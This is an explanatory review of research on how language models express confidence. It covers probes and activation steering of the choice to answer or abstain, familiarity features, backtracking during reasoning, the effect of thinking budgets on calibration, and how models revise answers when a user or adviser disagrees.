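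Ji and colleagues found that the correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty varies with the questions. In the smaller Llama model, it was 0.59 on TriviaQA but 0.05 on PopQA, while a version with 70 billion parameters reached 0.59 on PopQA. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and an internal probe in small Qwen models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes stated confidence in its own experiments as a yes-or-no check of whether the output looks plausible, which misses errors that a probe can detect.

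Training can strengthen the connection between a model's internal signals and its stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave high confidence ratings to many of its wrong answers. After training for calibration, it gave many of these answers low ratings without lowering every rating. The paper concludes that the training mainly improved how the late layers turn existing signals into a rating. Separate directions may therefore be specific to particular models and prompts.

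It is also unclear what the accuracy probes measure. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that saw only the words in the question. At the first layer where a probe became informative, it did no better than the word classifier in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall. Such a probe may recognise the kinds of question that are hard for models without detecting anything about the model's knowledge of the particular question. Miao and Ungar's probe also reads the activations before the model answers, so it could have the same limitation.

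Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested directions built from the difference between correct and incorrect answers in 12 models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. On three sets of knowledge questions, the direction was 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points less accurate at picking the right answer than the best method based on the model's output. It seemed mostly to reproduce the model's own choice. On TruthfulQA, however, the direction did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models. These tests involved choosing an answer rather than rating one, so a probe could still improve on a poor stated confidence. But token confidence is easier to get and may already contain much of the same information.

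An operator with labelled questions should therefore compare a probe with corrected token confidence and corrected stated confidence before building a steering system. If the probe ranks answers no better than these two measures, adaptive steering cannot add information to the model's ratings.

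## Activation steering of the decision to answer or abstain

Activation steering can also change whether a model answers at all. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In the first three phases of their experiment, they checked whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain, then altered one model's activations to see if its decisions changed. The fourth phase put a threshold in the prompt.

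### Confidence predicts abstention

In Phase 1, four models answered the 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions without the option to abstain. Another model had written the wrong options, which ranged from plausible to absurd. For example, "Golden Gate" was one of the options for a question about who received an engineering award in 2010. The researchers recorded both the token confidence used in the fourth phase and the model's stated confidence, which they measured by asking it, in a separate pass, to rate its answer on a scale of ten verbal labels.

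Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in the first phase. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy at about 64%, so its choices of when to abstain were only slightly better than chance.

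Even so, confidence was the best predictor of these choices. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its token confidence was about 77%, and near that point each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how closely Wikipedia text matched it. The halfway point was 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters and only 38% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion, so models with the same confidence can abstain at very different rates.

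Stated confidence and token confidence each improved the prediction of the models' decisions, as they did when the prompt stated a threshold. But stated confidence was a weak predictor of right answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. The models' decisions therefore seem to depend partly on something other than the chance of being right. (The 0.90 given earlier for GPT-4o comes from the paper's description of its calibration step. The paper doesn't explain why the values there are higher.)

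### Steering Gemma towards and away from answering

Phase 3 used only Gemma. The researchers built the vector as a difference between two averages, as in the previous section, but sorted the runs by a margin:

m = confidence in the best real option − confidence in abstaining

They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They chose 25 runs from those with the largest margins and 25 from those with the smallest, balancing the selection so that the vector would not favour a particular option number. Confidence in the best option averaged 0.64 in the large-margin group and 0.29 in the small-margin group, where confidence in abstaining was almost as high, at 0.27.

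They scaled the vector to 3% of the activation's length, multiplied it by factors from -2 to 2, and added it at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. They tested this on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

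The table shows the results per 100 questions. The scores use the earlier penalty scale, on which a wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75.

| | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Right answers | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Score per question, t = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
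| Score per question, t = 0.75 | −0.21 | −0.79 |

Moving from low-confidence to high-confidence steering adds about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. At t = 0.5, this hardly changes the score, because the added answers are right about half the time. At t = 0.75, both settings score worse than a model that always abstains, and low-confidence steering loses less only because it produces fewer answers.

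At the low-confidence end of the steering range, Gemma gave 40% as many right answers as at the high-confidence end and 68% fewer wrong ones. These two figures add up to 108%, compared with about 100% if it had abstained at random. When a prompt merely allowed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to say "I don't know", the total was 131%, though on different questions. Steering may also have changed which option Gemma picked, and these totals don't measure that.

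At t = 0.5, not steering Gemma may score better than steering it to either extreme. In Phase 2, it answered 41.6% of all 1,000 questions correctly. The paper's other figures are inconsistent, but the share of wrong answers was either 27% or 31%, which gives a score between 0.10 and 0.14. The comparison is rough because Phase 3 used only half of those questions.

### What the mediation analysis can show

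Steering could reduce abstention by making Gemma more confident in its answers, or by making it willing to answer at a lower confidence. Mediation analysis is meant to separate such effects. It estimates how much steering changes an intermediate quantity (a mediator) and how much that quantity changes the outcome, then multiplies the two estimates.

Kumaran and colleagues used two mediators. The first was how much steering changed the margin m on each question. The second was how much steering changed the decision rule. To measure this, they fitted curves relating confidence in the best option to the chance of abstaining, then compared the curves with and without steering at the same confidence. For example, if Gemma abstained on 40% of questions at a confidence of 0.4 without steering and on 30% with steering, the rule changed by 10 percentage points.

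Each unit of steering lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82, enough to reduce abstention from 66.5% to about 7% over the full range of four units. Redistributed confidence accounted for 0.55 of the 0.82 (67%), the changed decision rule for 0.22 (26%), and a remaining direct effect for 0.32 (39%). These shares total more than 100% because effects on log-odds don't simply add up, so they are only a rough guide to relative importance.

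The analysis assumes that steering changes confidence first, which then changes the decision, and that nothing unmeasured affects both. Comparing each question with itself rules out fixed differences between questions as an explanation. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, with 71% of the effect going through redistributed confidence. But they did not set Gemma's confidence independently of the steering, so steering could have changed something else that affected both confidence and abstention.

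The first mediator, the change in m, has a more basic problem because it is a finer measurement of the decision itself. Gemma printed the most likely of the five numbers, so it abstained exactly when m was negative, and a strong link between the change in m and the decision was almost guaranteed. The steering vector has a similar problem, because the researchers built it by contrasting cases in which Gemma clearly preferred to answer with cases in which it nearly abstained. The experiment shows that a small push in the middle layers can control the decision, but it is weaker evidence that the push works by changing an estimate of how likely Gemma is to be right.

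A later experiment avoids much of this circularity. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran built vectors for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) from runs without an abstention option. One vector, v, contrasted high and low stated confidence, and another, u, contrasted high and low token confidence. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so Kumaran removed the part of v that lay along u:

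v′ = v − ((v · u) / (u · u)) u

Steering along −v′, towards low stated confidence, made Gemma 4 abstain more often when it later had to choose between showing its answer and saying "I don't know". Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The part of u separate from v also affected abstention. Stated confidence therefore has its own connection to the decision, at least in this model. Kumaran didn't repeat the test on Gemma 3, where the two vectors were too similar to separate cleanly (cosine of about 0.80).

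### Why more confidence doesn't mean better judgement

As with stated confidence, a fixed push can't target only the questions a model would get right. Suppose Gemma's margin is 0.2 on a question it would get right, −0.1 on one it would get wrong and −0.3 on another it would get right. Raising every margin by 0.2 makes it answer the second question, which adds an error. Raising them by 0.4 makes it answer all three. As the push grows, Gemma starts answering questions in order of their original margins. In a real model, the push affects some questions more than others, but not necessarily the ones the model would get right.

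This limit is stronger because both groups the researchers used to build the vector contained only correct answers. The difference between the groups therefore couldn't represent the difference between right and wrong answers.

Gemma's activations may have contained little information about correctness beyond its confidence. At the token where Kumaran and colleagues applied the steering, a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than token confidence. Anything the probe detected beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. After accounting for both measures, the researchers could still predict abstention from the activations with an AUROC of 0.77, but they could not identify the information that made this possible.

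Kumaran found an even larger gap in Gemma 4, using activations from just after the model had answered. One probe predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the request to decide. A probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01, so steering the decision need not affect the correctness signal, much as Miao and Ungar found for stated confidence and accuracy.

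### Features for familiar names

Other researchers have studied how a model's processing of the question leads to this decision. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and the texts that activate it often suggest what it represents. One way to steer a model is to add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation.

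Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active for *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

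The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of them. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case the model invented details about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering.

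The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. Steering a model towards abstention with this feature may therefore impair its recall as well as make it less likely to answer. If so, a refusal under steering doesn't show that the unsteered model lacked the answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit causes the model to reply that it has too little information to answer. Features for known entities suppress that circuit, which lets the model answer a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, until the researchers activated the "known answer" features. It then consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

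The same error can happen without any intervention, when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. Recognition suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. This is a good reason not to treat familiarity as a measure of correctness. Strengthening a familiarity feature would make such errors more likely, while weakening it would also make the model refuse questions it could answer correctly.

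### Tests at natural strengths

Work in 2026 has cast doubt on how much models normally rely on these features. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as long as the activation, while those in the Gemma 3 experiment were at most 6% of its length. A push as large as Ferrando's might cause refusals through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this using values that the features take on ordinary questions. They reproduced the strong steering effect of the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2, but changing the feature within its natural range barely affected abstention. Abstention rose only when they pushed the feature beyond that range.

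They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from the unknown case into the known one. They measured the result as

ρ = (abstention after copying − abstention before) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known ones)

If a model abstained on 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones, and copying raised the 10% to 15%, ρ would be 5/50, or 0.1. A ρ of 1 would mean that the feature carried the whole difference. For both published features, copying transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The method detected an effect for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions, so the weak result for the entity features was not simply a failure of the test.

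Directions built from the average difference between known and unknown entities gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), copying in the "unknown" value strongly increased abstention, but copying in the "known" value did little to reduce it. Gemma 2 showed roughly the opposite pattern. A model may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy has little effect, or it may abstain only when several signals occur together.

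Che and Li describe two other audits from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction for detecting made-up entities can differ from the one that steers refusals. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration, and that removing several features increased hallucination.

### A refusal that turns into an answer

Steering at a single token can also change how a reply begins without changing the rest of it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this on questions that a model had answered wrongly. In Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, steering made most of these replies begin like a refusal, usually with the word "As". Only about a third became real refusals. In the others, the model went on to answer.

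Kazei got the same one-in-three rate without steering, by forcing the reply to start with the first few words of the refusal, so steering had no advantage in this case. Gemma 2 completed 87% of the refusals when the steering vector was longer than the activation, but only 30% to 40% with shorter vectors.

Counting refusals by their opening phrases can therefore overstate the effect of steering. Ferrando and colleagues identified refusals by searching for common phrases, so their refusal rates could be somewhat too high. But Che and Li classified replies with a language model, whose labels they checked against human ones, and still found a strong effect in Gemma. Phrase matching therefore can't explain all of the effect.

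In Qwen3, three methods for finding the refusal direction gave vectors 50 to 81 degrees apart, and all three vectors worked, so the success of any one vector doesn't show that it is the one the model uses. Steering away from refusal mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, while answers that had been correct stayed correct. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and doesn't change the underlying knowledge.

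### How far steering generalises

No experiment described here shows that one steering vector works across models, subjects and reply formats. Kumaran and colleagues steered one model on single-number replies and say it is unclear whether the approach would work when uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. The entity features had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 than in the smallest Gemma. On Kazei's main test set, unsteered Qwen3 refused only questions about events after its training data ended, so a direction based on those refusals may partly reflect recent dates.

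Adjusting the steering for each question requires a probe that also generalises. Kazei trained probes to predict correct answers on one set of questions and tested them on others. The probe for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but for Qwen3 and Gemma 2 this advantage collapsed. An adaptive system built on a probe that transfers poorly could steer in the wrong direction when users change the subject, much as an external threshold fails when its labelled questions are no longer representative.

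Steering may also lose its effect during a long reply. McKenzie (2026) studied models that recover from steering partway through an answer. Recovery helps when the steering is harmful, but a model can't distinguish harmful steering from an operator's attempt to make it more cautious, so it may recover from both.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) report in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* that a fixed, manually chosen strength often steers a model too little or too much. Their method calibrates both the direction and the strength of steering, and makes no correction when an improvement is too uncertain. They found that it reduced errors without degrading performance on several datasets and model families.

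Before relying on a vector to control abstention, an operator should read full replies at several steering strengths and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Judged by abstention rate alone, control over Gemma 3 would have looked precise, but only about half of the extra answers were right.

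## Reconsidering an answer during reasoning

A reasoning model often reaches an answer several times before it replies. It states a result, writes "Wait" or "But", and then checks the result or tries another method. This is called backtracking. For example, on a competition problem whose answer is 107, Olmo 3 reached 107 and then added, "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller."

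An operator can change how often a model reconsiders its answer by steering its activations, inserting sentences into its reasoning, or changing its thinking budget (the number of tokens it may spend on reasoning).

### Most checks leave the answer unchanged

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often three models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer. The models were Olmo 3, Qwen3 and R1 Distill, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1. The models produced about 9,400 runs on questions from AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), two other mathematics sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro.

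A sentence counted as a proposal if it gave an answer and the model could plausibly have stopped soon afterwards. In about 87% of runs, the model proposed only one answer, which it stated five to nine times on average, depending on the model. The paper's headline figure of about eight proposals also includes runs in which the model considered more than one answer. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" came directly after 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals, but after less than 2% of the final ones.

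So most of the visible self-doubt in these runs doesn't change the answer. The checks could still be worth the tokens, since nobody can tell in advance which one will find an error.

### Steering confidence changes backtracking

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model stops checking because it has become confident enough. After each proposed answer, they made the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The ratings barely predicted whether the model would stop there. The rank correlation was 0.15 out of a possible 0.59, and in runs that ended with a wrong answer it was 0.01.

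The activations were more informative. The researchers built a confidence direction from these ratings, as in the earlier steering experiments, and a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They tested both on 500 proposals, half of them final, usually with a push equal in magnitude to a typical activation. The table shows the difference in results between pushing one way and pushing the other.

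| Model | Direction | Change in the chance of a backtracking word (percentage points) | Change in stated confidence (0–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |
| R1 Distill | Commitment | 81.4 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction came only from ratings, but it controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which came from backtracking. The commitment direction, however, hardly changed stated confidence. Even low ratings, which had more room to rise than ratings near 9, moved by less than a point on average.

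One possible explanation is that an internal sense of confidence influences both the rating and the choice to backtrack, while the commitment direction acts closer to the output. When the researchers translated Olmo's directions into vocabulary, the low end of the confidence direction matched words like "questionable" and "uncertain", while the low end of the commitment direction matched "However" and "But". Suppressing those words may not change whatever led to them. But the researchers tested the commitment direction's effect on ratings only by applying it at the end of the rating request, so they didn't test whether suppressing a "Wait" at the proposal would raise a later rating.

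Confidence also tends to rise during a run, so the confidence direction might only have separated late proposals from early ones. To check this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position between the two groups, and the new direction kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

It is less clear how much the models rely on this direction without steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, an activation's position along it predicted fairly well whether the model would stop, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 out of a possible 0.87. In R1 Distill, the correlation was zero. Models also sometimes stop without sounding confident, saying that they have already spent a lot of time on the problem.

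### Inserting a sentence instead

An operator without access to activations could try to end the checking by writing a confident sentence into the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues added a sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is 107" to proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They also tried a neutral sentence ("So the answer is 107") and, separately, pushing the activations once along the confidence direction at the end of the proposal.

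Without intervention, the models ended their reasoning within the next 128 tokens in 3% to 11% of cases. The table shows how much each method raised that share, in percentage points.

| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence added | 6.2 | 18.2 | 23.8 |
| Confident sentence added | 15.9 | 27.3 | 44.2 |
| Confidence steering | 10.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 |

The confident sentence worked best in all three models, but in Qwen3 and R1 Distill more than half of its effect came from repeating the answer alone. Steering cut the probability of the next backtracking word by 48 to 71 points, compared with 3 to 31 points for the confident sentence, yet it ended fewer runs. A model can evidently keep checking without first writing "Wait", so counting such words is a poor way to measure whether a setting has shortened the reasoning.

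Steering had the largest effect when the aim was to create doubt. Qwen3 normally finished within 256 tokens of its final proposal 98% of the time. Adding a doubtful sentence after the proposal lowered this rate by 5 percentage points, replacing the proposal with a doubtful one lowered it by 16, and steering towards low confidence lowered it by 28. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering is the more reliable method. These results support that conclusion better than the results for ending a run do.

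### Rescued and spoiled answers

The researchers next steered every token after a proposal until the run ended. At each model's best steering strength, steering towards confidence after proposals before the last one shortened the rest of the run by 1,323 tokens on average and removed two to six later proposals. Steering towards doubt added 2,511 tokens and three to six proposals.

Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, partly because the researchers chose strengths that kept it nearly constant. When they doubled the push towards doubt in Qwen3, runs grew by more than 14,000 tokens on average and accuracy fell by 41 points.

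A stable average could hide many answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The appendix covers two groups of proposals where such changes were most likely. The first group is wrong proposals on questions where the model had found the right answer at some point, in the same run or another. The second is right proposals on questions the model had got wrong in at least one run. The table shows how often the continued run ended with the opposite result.

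| | Towards doubt | No steering | Towards confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rescued, Olmo 3 | 18.5% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Wrong proposals rescued, Qwen3 | 17.5% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| Wrong proposals rescued, R1 Distill | 18.8% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Right proposals spoiled, Olmo 3 | 8.8% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Right proposals spoiled, Qwen3 | 13.1% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Right proposals spoiled, R1 Distill | 12.7% | 8.6% | 6.4% |

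Across all three models, steering towards doubt corrected 15 more of the 744 initially wrong answers and spoiled 15 more of the 652 initially right ones. Steering towards confidence corrected 24 fewer and spoiled 13 fewer. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but they look like the result of shifting the threshold for reconsidering an answer. The added doubt made the models reconsider right and wrong answers alike, and didn't help them tell the two apart.

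Even without steering, the models corrected only about one in six of these wrong proposals, although they had reached the right answer to the same question at some point.

### Steering from the first token

In normal use, an operator doesn't know where the proposals will come, so Cheng and colleagues also steered whole runs towards confidence, using a steering vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. The steering began either at the start of the run or after 5,000 tokens. The table gives averages over the five sets of questions.

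| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3 | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1 Distill | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Olmo 3's accuracy fell most on AIME, from 80.8% to 75.8%. That is a difference of only six runs out of 120, and the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. Olmo's average loss of 2.3 points is stronger evidence that accuracy declined, since its interval excludes zero.

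Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought Olmo's AIME accuracy back up to 79.2% and recovered most of the average loss over the three models, but lost at least half of the savings. The paper suggests that early steering makes a model overconfident at steps that all its later work depends on. A simpler explanation is that the delayed version steers less. School mathematics problems usually take far fewer than 5,000 tokens, so most of those runs got no steering.

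### Where backtracking comes from

Base models rarely backtrack, but they may already contain some of what backtracking requires. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with a version that DeepSeek trained to reason. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and built a steering vector from each model's activations shortly before the text backtracked. The best vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

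The base model's vector made the reasoning model write "Wait" and "Hmm" about as often as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors were similar (cosine 0.74), but neither made the base model backtrack. Training therefore seems to have connected a signal already present in the base model to a new behaviour.

Ward and colleagues don't identify what the signal represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. Given the steering results above, uncertainty is an obvious candidate, but the two papers used different models and didn't compare their directions. The signal also can't be the whole mechanism, because it is present in much of the text where the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent where it does.

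### Does a longer thinking budget improve calibration?

Most operators can't steer activations, but many services let them set a thinking budget or choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether more reasoning makes confidence more accurate.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked it to guess whether the panel's scientists had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. With no reasoning, the model was right on 41.7% of 300 statements. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and was back at 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. As the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's guesses went from 6% to 21% above the scientists'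 average rating.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't use this kind of reasoning, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, R1 Distill had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. (The published tables give two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical scores in every column. This is probably a copying error, so some of the 36 comparisons are doubtful.)

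The two studies measured different things. Lacombe and colleagues tested whether a model could guess how sure other people were, but didn't measure how sure it was of its own guesses. A model could guess other people's confidence badly and still be well calibrated about its own answers. Their evidence of growing overconfidence also comes from one model and small reasoning budgets. Yoon and colleagues measured calibration in the usual sense, but mostly compared models that differed in training as well as in how long they reasoned.

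Their most useful experiment avoids that problem by editing the reasoning of a single model. They took R1 Distill's own reasoning, removed one element at a time, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
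| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking left accuracy almost unchanged, but nearly quadrupled ECE and lowered AUROC. So checks that don't change an answer can still make the model's stated confidence in it more reliable. This is a reason to be careful with steering that shortens reasoning, since Cheng and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy and length but not on calibration.

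The hedges brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on average, but made that confidence less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 runs from 15 models and found that reasoning training consistently increased self-correction and admissions of uncertainty. But these admissions often either didn't predict whether the answer was right or were associated with wrong answers. This association doesn't show that hedging causes errors, because a model probably hedges more on hard questions.

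However, when Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve.

### Studies from 2026

Newer studies that vary the effort of a single model mostly find that more effort helps only at first, or not at all. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of 200 multiple-choice questions three times at each of three effort levels. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, and was 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the early gain may have come from more correct answers.

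In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate statistics, such as how common a disease is, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. At every effort level the ranges were far too narrow, containing the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More effort made the ranges somewhat wider relative to the estimates, but didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, so it too improved most with the first increase.

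*QuantSightBench* (2026) found more favourable results. Greater reasoning effort generally improved the ranges models gave for forecasts, though GPT-5.1 gained little. However, the forecasting model in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning.

These results suggest that some reasoning usually helps calibration and that the benefit of adding more depends on the model and the task. They don't support the claim that long reasoning generally harms calibration. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks, which may be why it helped so little with the health statistics. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy rose to 88.3%, far higher than with any thinking budget, but the search may have found the reports that contain the labels.

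### Reasoning affects each kind of confidence differently

Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers measure confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made token confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Sampling consistency stayed reliable and often improved, while P(True) gave mixed results.

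By the time a model gives its final answer, its reasoning has usually stated that answer, so the probability of the answer's tokens mostly reflects the model repeating its own conclusion. In one example, a model misread a measurement as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. Its token confidence in the wrong answer rose as the reasoning approached that answer, and ended up higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

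Repeated runs avoid this problem because each one reasons from the beginning and can reach a different conclusion. An operator who raises the thinking budget should therefore refit any external threshold based on token confidence, and consider replacing it with one based on sampling consistency. That would multiply the compute needed, since Welch and colleagues used ten complete runs for every question.

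## Revising an answer after disagreement

Users often question a model's answer, sometimes giving a reason and sometimes only asking "Are you sure?" Unlike backtracking, which starts in the model's own reasoning, this doubt comes from the user and may be mistaken. A model revises well if it adjusts its confidence in proportion to the evidence in the objection and changes its answer only when another answer becomes more likely than the original.

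### How much an objection should count

Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time picks the other option. If the model is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 40% of the time. If the model is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens 60% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that the model is right:

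(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61

The model should lower its confidence from 70% to 61% and keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 78%. The model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's original confidence of 70%. This assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's.

The question "Are you sure?" comes with no stated accuracy, so how much it should lower the model's confidence depends on how much more often users ask it about wrong answers than about right ones. If they ask twice as often about wrong answers, the model's odds of being right fall from 7:3 to 7:6, a probability of 54%, and it should still keep its answer. But the question can also prompt the model to check its work, which may reveal evidence of a mistake.

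### Clinging to a visible answer and overreacting to criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this Bayesian benchmark. They asked each model which of two latitudes was right for a city and measured its token confidence after temperature scaling. A second prompt then described a fictional adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

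Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When an adviser disagreed with the first answer, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with that answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. With its first answer visible, Gemma switched only when the adviser disagreed.

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value, in percentage points.

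| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | +21 | 0 |
| Adviser agrees | +9 | +5 |
| Adviser disagrees | +9 | −30 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma too confident in it, even with no new information. Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the amount implied by Bayes' theorem, while agreement changed it by about the right amount (1.10 times). In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the correct size would lower the model's confidence from 70% to 46%, and it would wrongly switch answers.

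The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers show the same overreaction. When a question has two options, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the model should ignore it. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually adopted this adviser's answer unless its own confidence was above 77%. For advisers that were right 60% and 70% of the time, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

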